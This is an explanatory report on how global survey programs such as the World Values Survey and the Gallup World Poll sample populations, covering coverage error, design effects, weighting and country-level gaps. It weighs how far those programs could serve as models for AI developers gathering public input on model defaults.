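# Global survey programs as templates for AI value input

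## How surveys sample a population, and what AI developers want from one

AI value input is information that a developer gathers from the public about how AI systems should behave, to shape a model's rules or training. OpenAI publishes the rules for its models in a document called the Model Spec. For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people ranked alternative model responses, and the company looked for places where their preferences differed from the Model Spec. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) describes a way to use public input in training. Researchers collect preferences on Polis, an online deliberation platform, turn them into a written "constitution" and fine-tune a language model to follow it. Both mainly concern defaults, meaning how a model behaves when the user has not asked for anything different.

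A developer whose model is used all over the world has to decide whose views should count towards the model's default behaviour. OpenAI had more than a billion active users by July 2026, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026), and ChatGPT's largest market by weekly users is India, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Executive Says India Is ChatGPT's Largest Market by Weekly Users* (2026). No company can interview them all, so it must ask a few thousand people and treat their answers as representative of everyone else's. It must also decide whether "everyone else" means only its users or includes people who never open a chatbot but are still affected by models, for instance when an employer uses one to sort job applications. Many of those people are hard to reach online. ITU (2026), the United Nations agency for digital technologies, estimates that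 2 billion people remain offline, and that 93 per cent of people in high-income countries use the internet, against 32 per cent in low-income ones. A developer that asks only the people it can reach through a website excludes those who are offline, perhaps without noticing.

Four survey programs have long surveyed people in many countries, including people with no internet access. The World Values Survey is an academic network that has studied values and beliefs in repeated waves since 1981. Gallup, a commercial polling company, regularly surveys most of the world's countries through the Gallup World Poll. Pew Research Center, a non-partisan research organisation in Washington, runs the Global Attitudes Survey on international affairs and social questions. Afrobarometer is an African research network that interviews people face to face about democracy, government and living conditions. Their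 methods differ a good deal, but they all use the same small body of sampling theory.

### From a population to a sample

A survey starts from a target population, the people its results should describe, such as all adults living in Kenya. It then needs a sampling frame, the list, map or set of phone numbers from which researchers draw the sample. The available frames vary by country. Lyberg, Pennell and colleagues (2021) point out in *AAPOR/WAPOR Task Force Report on Quality in Comparative Surveys* that several European countries keep population registers good enough to sample individuals from directly, while elsewhere field staff have to do part of the selection on the ground. In their view, countries in a comparative survey can use different frames and different degrees of clustering, as long as they share one definition of the target population.

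Frames are never complete. Coverage error arises when some of the target population is missing from the frame and differs from the rest. If people without a phone held the same views as people with one, leaving them out would not bias the results, but a phone survey cannot show whether they do. Some gaps are deliberate. Household surveys generally leave out soldiers, prisoners, hospital patients, homeless people and nomads, mostly because interviewers would struggle to reach them, according to Yansaneh's *Overview of sample design issues for household surveys*, a chapter in a United Nations volume on developing and transition countries. Yansaneh considers accidental gaps more serious, such as a dwelling that the person compiling the list overlooked or a lodger whom nobody mentioned. Both kinds of gap make the surveyed population smaller than the intended one, and the United Nations handbook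 *Designing Household Survey Samples* states that results apply only to the population from which the sample came.

Non-response is a different failure, in which people in the sampling frame are selected but refuse or never come to the door. It biases the result when those who answer differ from those who do not. Yang, Dempsey and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the big data paradox for various estimands using vaccination data*, give the example of a COVID-19 questionnaire, which people worried about infection may be more willing to fill in. People who are keen on AI, or alarmed by it, are plausibly more willing to fill in a questionnaire about AI.

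How people enter the sample matters as much as who is in the frame. In a probability sample, everyone in the frame has a known, non-zero chance of selection. The chances need not be equal, because researchers can correct for known differences by weighting, which means counting some answers more than others. Someone half as likely to be selected as everyone else counts twice. In an opt-in sample, people volunteer, for example by joining a paid online panel, and nobody knows their chances of selection. Researchers can still weight an opt-in sample to have the right proportions of women or graduates, but they then have to assume that the graduates who volunteered think like those who did not.

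### Two-stage selection

Few countries have a usable list of all their adults, and sending interviewers to 1,200 scattered addresses would be very expensive. Most large face-to-face surveys therefore select respondents in stages. Researchers first divide the country into strata, usually regions split into urban and rural parts, and draw a separate sample from each. This stratification guarantees that every region appears in the sample and makes estimates more precise when people within a stratum resemble one another. Researchers then use clustering within each stratum, which means they draw small areas called primary sampling units, often the enumeration areas of the last census, and interviewers hold several interviews in each one.

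If every area had the same chance of selection, and interviewers spoke to the same number of people in each, residents of small areas would be far too likely to take part. The standard remedy is to select areas with probability proportional to size, so that an area with twice the population has twice the chance. Take a country of 6 million adults, in which a survey draws 150 areas this way and holds 8 interviews in each. An area of 600 adults enters the sample with probability 150 × 600/6,000,000, or 1.5 per cent. Once it is in, each of its adults has a chance of 8/600. Multiplying the two gives

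150 × 600/6,000,000 × 8/600 = 1/5,000.

For an area of 3,000 adults the first factor is five times larger and the second five times smaller, so the answer is again 1 in 5,000. In general, with *a* areas, *m* interviews in each, *M*ᵢ adults in area *i* and *M* adults in the country, each adult's chance is

(*a* × *M*ᵢ/*M*) × (*m*/*M*ᵢ) = *am*/*M*.

The area's own size cancels out. The villager and the city-dweller have the same chance, and every interviewer has the same amount of work.

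This depends on the population counts being right, and Yansaneh notes that they are often badly out of date because of migration, war or urban growth. Suppose the census recorded 600 adults in an area that now has 1,200. The area's chance of selection is still 1.5 per cent, but each resident's chance within it has fallen to 8/1,200, so their overall chance is 1 in 10,000. The survey team can give the eight people interviewed a weight of two, or it can interview at the planned rate of 8 per 600, which means 16 interviews in this area. The second option keeps everyone's chance equal but makes the workload unpredictable.

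The example also skips a step, because interviewers normally choose a household first and then one adult in it. Where there is no address list, they may follow a random route, a fixed walking rule such as calling at every fifth residence (the example in Pew Research Center's *Survey Mode and Sample Design*). If households have equal chances of selection, an adult who lives alone is four times as likely to take part as one of four adults in a household, and the weights have to correct for that too. The known selection probabilities become less reliable as interviewers make more of these choices themselves. Lyberg and colleagues cite a review of the European Social Survey that found more signs of bias in samples that gave interviewers more control over selection. The likely reason is undocumented substitution, in which an interviewer finds nobody at home, tries next door and does not record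 the change.

### The margin of error and the price of clustering

Even a perfect random sample differs from the population by chance. For a proportion *p* estimated from *n* people drawn independently, the 95 per cent margin of error is

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

About 95 in 100 such samples would give an estimate within the margin of error of the true value. The margin is widest when the proportion *p* is 0.5, where it comes to 2.8 percentage points with 1,200 interviews. The size of the country barely affects the margin, so 1,200 interviews would describe a country of 600 million about as precisely as one of 6 million. Yansaneh's fuller formula multiplies the variance by 1 − *n*/*N*, where *n* is the sample size and *N* is the population, but for 1,200 people out of 6 million that factor is 0.9998.

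Clustering makes the margin wider, because neighbours tend to resemble each other. They often have similar incomes and may share attitudes on the issues of the day, so the eighth interview in a village adds less information than the first. The design effect measures this loss. It is the factor by which clustering and weighting inflate the variance of an estimate over a simple random sample of the same size. For clustering alone it is approximately

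1 + (*m* − 1)ρ,

where *m* is the number of interviews per area and ρ, the intra-class correlation, measures how alike neighbours are on the question at hand. It is 0 if they are no more alike than strangers and 1 if they all give the same answer. With *m* = 8 and ρ = 0.05 the design effect is 1 + 7 × 0.05 = 1.35. Dividing the number of interviews by it gives the effective sample size, so 1,200 interviews are worth about 889 independent ones. The margin of error grows by the square root of 1.35, from 2.8 to 3.3 points.

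That is a modest price, but it rises quickly when neighbours are more alike or when interviewers do more in each place. For 1,200 interviews in total:

| Interviews per area (*m*) | Similarity of neighbours (ρ) | Design effect | Effective sample size | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.05 | 1.35 | 889 | ±3.3 points |
| 20 | 0.05 | 1.95 | 615 | ±4.0 points |
| 8 | 0.20 | 2.40 | 500 | ±4.4 points |
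| 20 | 0.20 | 4.80 | 250 | ±6.2 points |

Questions about values may well belong in the lower half of this table, because people in the same village or neighbourhood often share a religion and political views. However, researchers have to estimate ρ separately for each question.

Surveys don't hold one interview in each of 1,200 areas because of the cost. If adding an area costs *C*₁ and adding an interview costs *C*₂, the number of interviews per area that gives the most precision for the money is roughly √((*C*₁/*C*₂) × (1 − ρ)/ρ). When a new area costs four times as much as another interview and ρ is 0.05, that number is about nine. The total budget does not appear in the formula, so a survey with a larger budget should visit more areas and hold the same number of interviews in each.

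### Why more interviews do not repair coverage error

Everything in the last few paragraphs concerns chance, and chance errors shrink as the sample grows. Coverage error does not. Its size is

share of the population missing from the frame × (average among those covered − average among those missing),

and the number of interviews appears nowhere in it. Suppose, with invented opinions, that 60 per cent of internet users and 40 per cent of everyone else want a model to refuse some kind of request, and that the frame contains internet users only. Where 93 per cent of people are online, the survey overstates support by 1.4 points, which hardly matters. Where 32 per cent are online, true support is 46.4 per cent, the survey finds 60, and a minority view looks like a comfortable majority. With 1,000 interviews the margin of error is 3.0 points. With 100,000 it is 0.3, and the survey is now very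 sure of a figure that is 13.6 points too high.

Statisticians rarely get to observe an error like this because they rarely know the true answer. COVID-19 vaccination was an exception because governments counted the doses. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared three American surveys with the official count. One recruited through Facebook and collected about 250,000 responses a week. At one point in April 2021 it was no more accurate than a simple random sample of fewer than ten people, and by May it overestimated the share of adults with a first dose by 17 percentage points. Another survey used a panel of about 1,000 people per wave, recruited them by randomly selecting postal addresses, and lent tablets to those without internet at home. It was off by 4 points at the same date in May, and its confidence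 intervals contained the official figure in 10 of 11 waves.

Their explanation uses an identity that breaks the error of a sample average into three factors:

error = *r* × √((*N* − *n*)/*n*) × σ.

Here σ is the spread of answers in the population and *r* is the correlation between a person's answer and whether the survey recorded it. In a large population the middle factor is very large, so even a tiny *r* can produce a large error. Yang and colleagues repeated the analysis for India, where the Facebook survey had a median of 25,000 respondents and a median error of 39 points. The typical *r* was only 0.004, but multiplying it by a middle factor of 224 and a spread of 0.47 gives an error of roughly 40 points.

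A larger *n* does not reduce the error when there is a gap in coverage. It reduces the middle factor, but as more internet users answer and people offline still never do, the link between answering and opinion grows stronger. *r* therefore rises enough to offset the reduction, and the error in the invented example stays at 13.6 points.

Coverage alone cannot explain the errors in the vaccination surveys, however. Active Facebook users made up 87 per cent of adults in the United States, compared with 40 per cent in India, yet the American survey was still badly wrong. Much of its error must therefore have come from who chose to respond. A probability sample does not guarantee an accurate estimate either. In the Indian comparison, a telephone survey with a probability sample of about 2,700 people missed by 16 points, which was less than half the error of a survey nine times its size.

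Weighting can correct a sample only for characteristics the weights include. In India, it reduced the share of men among the Facebook respondents from 84 to 66 per cent, compared with 52 per cent in the census. The weights did not include education, and 74 per cent of the weighted sample had been to college, compared with 13 per cent of adults. Adding education to the weights does not guarantee accurate estimates either. The US Census Bureau's online survey, with about 75,000 responses a wave, matched the population on education and race after weighting but still overestimated vaccination by 14 percentage points. Weighting also cannot add the views of a group with nobody in the sample.

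The designers of the Facebook survey replied in *Big data, big problems* (2021) that no single number can show whether a survey is fit for every purpose, and that theirs was useful for tracking trends. Yang and colleagues partly support this: in the United States, the survey's estimate of weekly change was typically off by only 0.7 points. But small errors in the same direction add up, and Bradley and colleagues found that the survey's total error grew from a few points in January to 17 by mid-May. A large, skewed sample of this kind could still help a developer track changes in opinion. To set a default, however, a developer needs to know how many people want the model to behave in a certain way, and these surveys were least accurate on figures of that kind.

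## The World Values Survey

Ronald Inglehart, a political scientist at the University of Michigan, founded the World Values Survey in 1981 as an offshoot of the European Values Study. It still works as a federation. In each country a principal investigator, usually an academic, raises the money, oversees the fieldwork and sends the data to the World Values Survey Association. The Association provides a common questionnaire, sets the sampling rules and merges the national files into one dataset that researchers can download for free.

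In a call for new investigators for wave 8, the current round, the World Values Survey (2025) offered recruits early access to every country's data and space for up to 40 questions of their own in return. Private companies, media organisations and charities could apply as well as universities, and investigators do not have to live in the country they survey.

The Association's strongest control is over the sample. In wave 7, which ran from 2017 to 2022, each team filled in a Survey Design Form with its sampling frame, every stage of selection, people's chances of selection, and its calculation of how many people it had to approach and interview. According to the World Values Survey's documentation for the wave, a Scientific Advisory Committee had to approve the design before the team hired a fieldwork agency or began collecting data. The target population was everyone aged 18 or over who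 had lived in a private household in the country for six months, whatever their nationality or language. However, teams only had to translate the questionnaire into languages spoken by at least 15 per cent of the population, so interviewers might not be able to survey people who spoke only a less common language.

### Effective sample size as a contract rule

The World Values Survey required at least 1,000 interviews per country until 2012, according to the notes on its combined data. Wave 7 instead set minimums for the effective sample size, which allows for the design effect. The minimum was 1,200 for countries with more than 2 million people and 1,000 for smaller ones. Large, diverse countries such as China, the United States, Russia and Brazil needed 1,500.

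Under such a rule, teams with different designs have to deliver the same precision. A team that can draw individuals from a national list needs about 1,200 interviews. A team that holds 10 interviews in each area, on a question where the similarity of neighbours (ρ) is 0.05, has a design effect of 1.45, so it needs 1,740. It also has to allow for refusals. In Egypt, 72 per cent of the households approached gave an interview, according to the World Values Survey Association's *Survey Methodology Report* for that country. At that rate, the team would have to approach about 2,400 households.

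Officially, only Argentina, Chile and Uruguay planned samples below the threshold. The Association publishes a note on each country's design, and *World Values Survey Wave 7 in Argentina* gives a target of about 1,000 people. But several other plans are hard to reconcile with the rule. *World Values Survey Wave 7 in South Korea* and *World Values Survey Wave 7 in Lebanon* both describe 1,200 interviews in groups of 10, and Egypt's team completed 1,200 in groups of 8. Leaving stratification aside, those samples have an effective size of 1,200 only if neighbours are no more alike than people chosen at random. If ρ is 0.05, the Korean and Lebanese samples are equivalent to about 830 independent interviews and the Egyptian one to about 890. *World Values Survey Wave 7 in Russia* describes a plan for 1,800 interviews in 150 areas, which at the same ρ would have an effective size of about 1,160,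 below the required 1,500.

Stratification can recover some of this loss, but probably not all. It appears that some teams read 1,200 as the number of interviews rather than the effective sample size, and that the committee accepted this. An AI developer that specifies an effective sample size in a contract should therefore have the agency recalculate it from the finished data, for the questions the developer cares about.

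### What different frames miss

The target population was the same everywhere on paper, but teams reached it in very different ways:

| Country | How the team found people | Planned interviews |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea | Resident registration figures and a polling company's address system | 1,200, face to face |
| New Zealand | Electoral roll | 1,200, by post |
| Lebanon | A research firm's own map of households | 1,200, face to face |
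| Russia | Electoral districts, then a walking route | 1,800, face to face |
| Serbia | Municipalities and settlements, then partly a walking route | About 1,200, face to face |

South Korea's team left out the island of Jeju because, by its figures, less than 1 per cent of the population lived there. Even if people on Jeju differed from everyone else by 30 points on some question, the national average would be off by less than 0.3 points.

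How interviewers found people in the rest of South Korea is more worrying. They were supposed to knock on doors and pick one adult per household by birthday, but they could also hold interviews in the street or a café. This is harmless if they were meeting the selected person elsewhere, but if they were stopping passers-by, those people's chances of selection are unknown. Interviewers also timed their visits by the age group they wanted, going in the daytime for the over-60s and in the evening for people in their thirties and forties. The finished sample matched the census to within a percentage point on age and sex, but this is little evidence that selection was random, because Gallup Korea, which ran the fieldwork, had steered the sample towards that match.

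New Zealand had a much better list. The law requires citizens and permanent residents to be on the electoral roll, so the team could sample individuals directly from it without clustering. The roll still misses people who have not registered and people on temporary visas, who belong to the target population after six months in the country. Non-response was probably the larger problem. According to the Association's note on New Zealand, the team planned up to four mailings per person, one more than in the previous wave. It expected too many older respondents and too few younger ones, and was not sure it would reach 1,200 respondents.

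In Lebanon, the household list itself was incomplete. The research firm Statistics Lebanon had mapped 810,000 of the country's 877,000 households. The missing 67,000, or 7.6 per cent, were in the southern suburbs of Beirut and the former security belt in the south. The suburbs are a stronghold of Hezbollah, the Shia party and armed movement, so opinion there on religion and politics may well differ from opinion elsewhere in the country. If listed and unlisted households differed by 30 points on a question, omitting the unlisted ones would put the national figure off by 2.3 points.

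The Lebanese design also defines its population inconsistently. The target was residents over 18, but the team selected Lebanese citizens, and interviewers listed only adults over 21 who were available when they called. Lebanon has a very large refugee population, mostly from Syria, so restricting the sample to citizens probably excluded more people than missing the unmapped households did.

Russia's team allocated its survey areas using the 2010 census, which was seven years old when the wave began, so places that had grown since 2010 were likely to be under-represented. The team left out prisons, military settlements, hospitals, hotels and boarding houses. It included Crimea and Sevastopol, which most governments regard as part of Ukraine, another participant in the wave.

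In Serbia the sampling frame covered only citizens. *World Values Survey Wave 7 in Serbia* reports that about two thirds of the interviewers were undergraduates and the rest were postgraduates or former students. The World Values Survey's master questionnaire lists at least three years of experience as "highly preferable", which few undergraduates could have had. The investigator trained the students, and supervisors checked at least 10 per cent of interviews afterwards. Managers checked 20 per cent in Russia and 30 per cent in South Korea. Experience and checking probably matter more when interviewers follow a random route than when they start from a list of names.

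World Values Survey Indonesia's *The World Values Survey* reports that the country's wave 8 survey also used student interviewers, and that the sample included 1,370 women and 928 men, with 213 women and 91 men in West Java. One plausible cause of the imbalance is that interviewers surveyed whoever was at home. Weighting can correct the ratio of women to men, but men who are at home when a student visits may differ from men who are out at work.

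### Missing countries and missing questions

A country takes part only if somebody wants to run the survey there and can pay for it. *Tracking the Pulse of the People* (Alexander, 2022), a grant record with a later final report, states that the seven completed waves cover 120 societies with 94.5 per cent of the world's population. That figure counts a country even if its only survey took place decades ago, and any single wave covers much less. By 2022, wave 7 had reached 64 countries and territories, of which only four were in sub-Saharan Africa: Ethiopia, Kenya, Nigeria and Zimbabwe. By the end of that wave, Afghanistan, Cuba, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, North Korea and Syria had never taken part.

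In its 2025 call, the World Values Survey especially sought investigators in Central America, sub-Saharan Africa, South-East Asia and the Middle East. Many people in several of these regions are offline, so the survey is often weakest in places that an online panel also misses.

Foreign institutions sometimes fill funding gaps. *World Values Survey*, an entry in the catalogue of the International Household Survey Network (IHSN), lists the TrustGov project at the University of Southampton as the sponsor of the wave 7 surveys in Vietnam and in Myanmar, which took part for the first time. According to the same entry, the Electoral Integrity Project at the University of Sydney paid for Tunisia's survey, and a World Bank program paid for Egypt's. Coverage therefore depends partly on which countries interest foreign researchers.

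Tight budgets can also leave parts of a country out of the survey. China's 2001 survey dropped six remote provinces, including Tibet and Qinghai, mainly because of the budget, according to IHSN. According to the Indonesian team, Wave 8 samples should cover at least 95 per cent of the population, though teams may leave out small regions, up to a limit of 1 to 3 per cent. Lebanon's household list, at 92.4 per cent, would have fallen short of that standard. Small exclusions barely change national averages, but they remove the people in those regions from the data, which matters to a developer who wants to know how a minority would react to a default.

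Politics can also determine which questions a team asks. Egypt's team dropped 36 items from wave 7. Matching their numbers to the master questionnaire shows that they included:

- confidence in the armed forces, the police, the courts, the government and elections
- corruption among officials, business people and journalists, and how often people have to pay bribes
- whether the government may monitor emails or collect information on people without their knowledge
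- whether homosexuality, prostitution, casual sex and sex before marriage are justifiable
- belief in God, and whether one's own religion is the only acceptable one
- worries about war, terrorism and civil war

The team gave one reason for the whole list, "sensitive for security reasons or for cultural reasons", and did not name any authority that had demanded the cuts. It may have been following orders or simply being careful. The choices were not entirely consistent, since interviewers could still ask about confidence in parliament and political parties, and about abortion and divorce. The team also replaced 17 of the sample's 150 areas for security reasons.

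Egypt's 2012 survey had already left out more than a dozen items "for security reasons", according to IHSN's *World Values Survey 2012* (2018). Developers cannot fill these gaps by weighting or buying a larger sample, and the missing items cover subjects on which they would most want local opinion, such as how a model should discuss homosexuality or criticism of the state.

### Who pays

Each team raises its own money, so the survey has no single price, but a few grants are public. A Swedish research foundation gave Alexander's project SEK 2,882,000 (roughly US$270,000 at the time of the fieldwork) to run wave 8 in South Africa. The polling company Ipsos interviewed 4,000 people face to face in seven languages, about three times the usual sample. The grant, which also covered preparing the dataset and a launch event, works out to about SEK 720, or just under US$70, per interview.

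Britain's grant is much larger. The Economic and Social Research Council awarded £1 million for the next British survey, according to *Understanding shifting values in the UK and the world*, from the Policy Institute at King's. The money has to cover project management and promotion of the data as well as interviews. Applicants had to show that they would comply with the World Values Survey's requirements and commit to an open tender for the survey agency, according to UKRI's *world values survey 2025 to 2027*. *U.S. participation in the 8th wave of the World Values Survey*, from the University of Michigan Institute for Social Research, proposes a probability sample of 2,500 adults, but its summary gives no budget.

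Wave 8 aims for more than 80 countries. The round would cost about US$22 million if each country's survey cost as much as South Africa's, or £80 million if each cost as much as Britain's. These figures are very rough, but they suggest why the Association would struggle to pay for everything itself.

Even small rule changes affect local teams. New Zealand's investigators complained that increasing the sample from 1,000 to 1,200 respondents added a lot to their postage and printing bills but barely improved precision. Their complaint was reasonable, since the margin of error for a simple random sample falls only from 3.1 to 2.8 percentage points.

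In Europe, two networks may seek funding in the same country, so the European Values Study (2023) signed an agreement with the Association for a joint survey in 2026 and 2027. It prefers a split sample, in which half the respondents answer one network's full questionnaire and half answer the other's. Each half has at least 1,200 people and represents the whole adult population. Everyone answers the questions that appear in both questionnaires. With a simple random sample of 2,400, the margin of error would be 2.0 percentage points for the shared questions and 2.8 for the rest.

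The split is optional. If a country's team cannot manage it, they should use the European Values Study's questionnaire, so the World Values Survey's own questions may not be asked there. If the two networks insist on separate surveys, they must not run them at the same time or apply to the same funding agency between 2025 and 2027, and the European Values Study has priority with public funders.

### The price in time, and wave 8

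In the Philippines, the wave 7 interviews took one week, from 3 to 9 December 2019, according to *World Values Survey 7* (2020), the technical report by Social Weather Stations, the polling organisation that ran them. Assembling the whole wave took more than six years, from 2017 until April 2024, when the Association added a 2022 survey of Uzbekistan and a 2023 survey of India, according to the European Values Study's *new dataset versions*. Before that update, the wave 7 data had no respondents from India, the world's most populous country.

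Wave 8 is following the same pattern. It began in January 2024 with Canada and Thailand, and the Association planned to finish in 2026. A year in, 17 more countries were in the field or due to start soon, while teams in Germany, Mexico, Kazakhstan and several other places were still looking for money. South Africa finished its interviews in December 2024. The British and Dutch teams scheduled theirs for 2026. According to its *Survey 2026*, the European Values Study started in its first country only in December 2025, with others following through 2026.

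The wave is therefore still incomplete in late 2026, and Alexander's final report puts its end at late 2028. A developer that wanted global opinion on a new kind of model behaviour could not wait for a cycle this long. The survey is better suited to values that change slowly, such as religiosity or trust in strangers, where an answer from 2024 will probably still hold in 2028.

### Do uneven designs spoil the comparison?

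Critics can fairly object that a gap between two countries in this data may come from differences in survey methods. One country posts questionnaires to named voters while another sends students along a walking route, and the two surveys may be five years apart. The standard reply is from the statistician Leslie Kish, whose argument is the starting point for the European Social Survey's *ESS6 sampling guidelines* (2023). He argued that sample designs need not be similar across countries, because the available resources differ so much, as long as every person has a known chance of selection. On this view, New Zealand's roll and Lebanon's household map are equally legitimate, and forcing New Zealand to use clusters would only make its results worse.

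The reply is sound, but it covers only designs that meet Kish's condition. Passers-by in a Korean street would not meet it, nor would Lebanese adults who were out when the interviewer called. Egypt's interviewers could also replace a household after three failed attempts, which favours people who are easy to find. Comparisons with earlier waves are also weaker because the rules then accepted some quota samples, in which interviewers fill set numbers of, say, young women or older men. According to IHSN, even teams with full probability samples were to plan only as many return visits "as the funding will allow".

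Kish's principle is about selection, so it also leaves out differences in how people answer. Most wave 7 countries used face-to-face interviews, but Canada and the Netherlands used web questionnaires, and the United States combined web and telephone. People tend to be more candid about sensitive subjects when no interviewer is present. If Canadians appear more accepting of casual sex than Nigerians, part of the gap may be because Canadians answered online. This problem will remain in wave 8, which is also expected to use a mix of modes, according to the International Political Science Association's call *New Topics for Inclusion into the World Values Survey-8 (2023-2026) Questionnaire*.

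For two samples that each have an effective size of 830 independent interviews, the margin of error on the difference between them is about 4.8 points, before allowing for coverage, mode or timing. A developer should not read much into a difference of 5 or even 8 points between two countries. Differences of 40 points, which are common on religion and sexual morality, are very unlikely to come from the sampling frame.

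Local control lets the network cover far more countries than it could if one funder had to pay for all of them. Local teams also know which lists exist, which languages they need and whom to ask for permission. But many of the faults described here do not follow from local control. The committee could let Lebanon use its own household map and still require interviewers to list every adult over 18, including those who are not at home. Other fixes, such as experienced interviewers and more return visits, cost money that a volunteer investigator may not have. An AI developer that paid for the fieldwork could leave the design to local teams and make payment depend on meeting the standard.

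## The Gallup World Poll

Gallup controls both the funding and the fieldwork of its World Poll, which the World Values Survey leaves to national teams. Gallup started the poll in 2005. It writes the questionnaire, designs each sample and hires a local firm in each country to conduct the interviews. According to Gallup (2025), the poll covers more than 150 countries and areas, usually with 1,000 interviews in each, and reaches many of them once a year. Jay Loschky, the company's Middle East director, told the software company Lumivero (2026) that the poll covers "at least 140 countries" in any single year.

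Gallup trains all the local firms from one manual, and interviewers may not depart from the translated script. Gallup staff program the questionnaire once for every country. The software logs how long each question took and can record the interviewer's location and the conversation, so Gallup can tell whether an interviewer rushed or never made the visit.

Lloyd's Register Foundation's *World Risk Poll 2026 Methodology* (2026) gives the fullest recent account of the Gallup World Poll's design. The Foundation, a British safety charity, pays for a block of questions in the Gallup poll every two years. In the poll's 2025 round, Gallup interviewed 143,459 people in 140 countries and territories. It interviewed people face to face in 93 of them, by telephone in 46 and online in China. Interviews ran from April 2025 to January 2026, whereas Wave 7 of the World Values Survey took more than six years.

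### Selecting people in their homes

The target population is civilians aged 15 or over who live in households. For a face-to-face survey, Gallup divides the country into strata by region or size of settlement and selects 100 to 125 clusters, with 8 or 10 interviews in each. How it selects them depends on what it knows about the population:

- With a recent census, it selects areas with probability proportional to size at every stage.
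- With figures only for provinces or districts, it selects at least 33 of those in proportion to size, then picks smaller areas within them by simple random sampling.
- With little more than a list of ward or village names, it picks wards or villages by simple random sampling.

The last method overrepresents residents of small wards. Weights can correct this only if Gallup learns the populations of the wards it picked, but it uses this method where it lacks those figures.

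Gallup's *Gambia 2025 Methodology* (2026) reports that the company used the 2013 census to form 12 strata, selected 100 wards in proportion to their number of households, and completed 1,008 interviews. The census was 12 years old by 2025, so wards that had grown since 2013 had too small a chance of selection.

In each cluster, a supervisor chooses a starting address in advance. The interviewer stands with their back to its entrance, turns right, and tries the third household along. The interviewer makes up to three attempts at a household, unless someone refuses outright, and then moves on to the third household after it. Anyone with their own cooking facilities, even just a small fire in a courtyard, counts as a household, so one building may contain several.

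Once someone in a household agrees to an interview, the interviewer lists everyone aged 15 or over who lives there, and a handheld computer picks one of them at random. If that person is out, the interviewer comes back later. If they refuse, or will be away for the rest of the fieldwork, the interviewer must move on to another household rather than interview someone else in this one.

This rule prevents interviewers from surveying whoever is at home, a practice that may explain the problem with the World Values Survey's Indonesian sample. A household can still be replaced, though, and the replacement is likely to be one where people are easier to find. In a few Middle Eastern and Asian countries, including Pakistan, the computer chooses only among adults of the interviewer's sex.

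Gallup's published margins of error are too small for surveys that cluster interviews. Its margin of ±3.9 points for the Gambia accounts for unequal weights but not for clustering. With about 10 interviews per ward and a similarity between neighbours (ρ) of 0.05, clustering raises the margin to ±4.7 points, and the 1,008 interviews are only as precise as about 440 independent ones. If ρ is 0.1, the value Lloyd's Register Foundation uses in its illustration, the margin is ±5.3 points. The Foundation explains the missing factor and how to add it, but its country table still gives the smaller margins. A developer who relies on that table may mistake chance differences between countries for real ones.

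### Selecting people by telephone

Gallup says it telephones people in countries where at least 80 per cent of the population has a phone and visits them elsewhere. In practice it mostly telephones in North America, Western Europe, the richer parts of Asia and the Gulf. Phone coverage can't be the only factor, though. In Cookpad and Gallup's *Cookpad Year 4 Methodology Document* (2022), written for a recipe company that bought questions in the poll, Gallup estimated coverage at 90 per cent or more in most of the countries it had previously surveyed face to face. It has since gone back to visiting people in most of them. It also telephoned people in Libya, Myanmar and Ukraine in 2025, presumably because visits were too dangerous.

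Most telephone samples use random-digit dialling. Gallup, or a firm it hires, takes a prefix the telecoms regulator has assigned to a mobile provider and adds four to six random digits. Many of these numbers belong to nobody, but unlisted numbers have the same chance of being selected as listed ones. Gallup draws a separate sample for each provider, in line with that provider's market share, and does the same for landlines by region.

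On mobile calls, interviewers normally interview whoever answers, if that person is at least 15. On landline calls, they ask for the person with the next birthday, or list the household's members and have a computer choose one. They call at least five times, on different days and at different hours. In rich countries, phone sampling frames like this miss very few people. *Singapore 2025 Methodology* (2026) reports that Gallup expected its mobile-only survey there to miss less than 2 per cent of the target population.

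Far more people are lost because they don't take part. Lloyd's Register Foundation gives these median response rates for 2025:

| Region | Mode | Median response rate |
|---|---|---|
| Northern and Western Europe | Telephone | 3% |
| Australia and New Zealand | Telephone | 4% |
| Northern America | Telephone | 12% |
| Southern Asia | Face to face | 65% |
| Central and Western Africa | Face to face | 70% |
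| Southern Africa | Face to face | 73% |

Rich countries are therefore easier to survey than poor ones in some respects but harder in others. In Denmark, Gallup can give nearly every adult a chance of selection, but very few of the people it selects answer its questions. In Mali, it leaves out whole regions, but most people across that part of Africa take part when asked. A low response rate does not prove that the results are biased, but it makes the European figures depend heavily on weighting.

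### Weighting within and between countries

Gallup weights its samples in two steps. It first corrects for unequal chances of selection. In a face-to-face survey, the factors include each area's and household's chance of selection and the number of people aged 15 or over in the home. In a telephone survey, they include the relative size of the landline and mobile frames and the greater chance of selecting people who have both. Gallup then adjusts the sample to match official figures on age and sex, and on education or social class where reliable figures exist. The Indian vaccination survey showed that education matters a good deal.

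These weights add up to the number of interviews in each country, so they are unsuitable for a world average. India's 3,058 interviews are about 2 per cent of the 2025 total, but India has more than a sixth of the world's people. For global results, Gallup rescales each country's weights to add up to its population aged 15 or over. An interview in India then represents hundreds of thousands of people, while one in Iceland represents fewer than a thousand.

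A developer that wanted its defaults to follow world opinion would need weights like these. India and China together have about a third of the world's population, so any global figure weighted this way depends heavily on some 6,000 interviews in those two countries.

### People and places outside the frame

The World Poll is a household survey, so it leaves out people in dormitories, barracks, rooming houses and other group quarters, as well as homeless people and nomads. Gallup may also drop areas that are dangerous for interviewers, thinly populated, or reachable only on foot, by animal or by small boat. The losses are small in most countries, but Lloyd's Register Foundation lists some large ones for 2025:

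| Country | Share of population excluded | What Gallup left out |
|---|---|---|
| Ethiopia | About 30% | Amhara, under a state of emergency; Harari; urban parts of the Somali and Tigray regions |
| Mali | 23% | Gao, Kidal, Mopti and Tombouctou, for security; very small settlements |
| Senegal | 20% | One commune, for security; small neighbourhoods and villages |
| Lebanon | About 10% | Hermel, Baalbek and Bint Jbeil, which Hezbollah controls |
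| India | Under 10% | The north-eastern states, Jammu and Kashmir, remote islands |

If people in the excluded parts of Ethiopia differed from other Ethiopians by 20 points on some question, the national figure would be off by 6 points. Gallup's 4.2-point margin of error for Ethiopia does not account for this. Senegal's exclusions are also large, but only one commune was unsafe. Gallup left out the small settlements because so few people live in each of them. Adding them would cost money but wouldn't put interviewers at risk.

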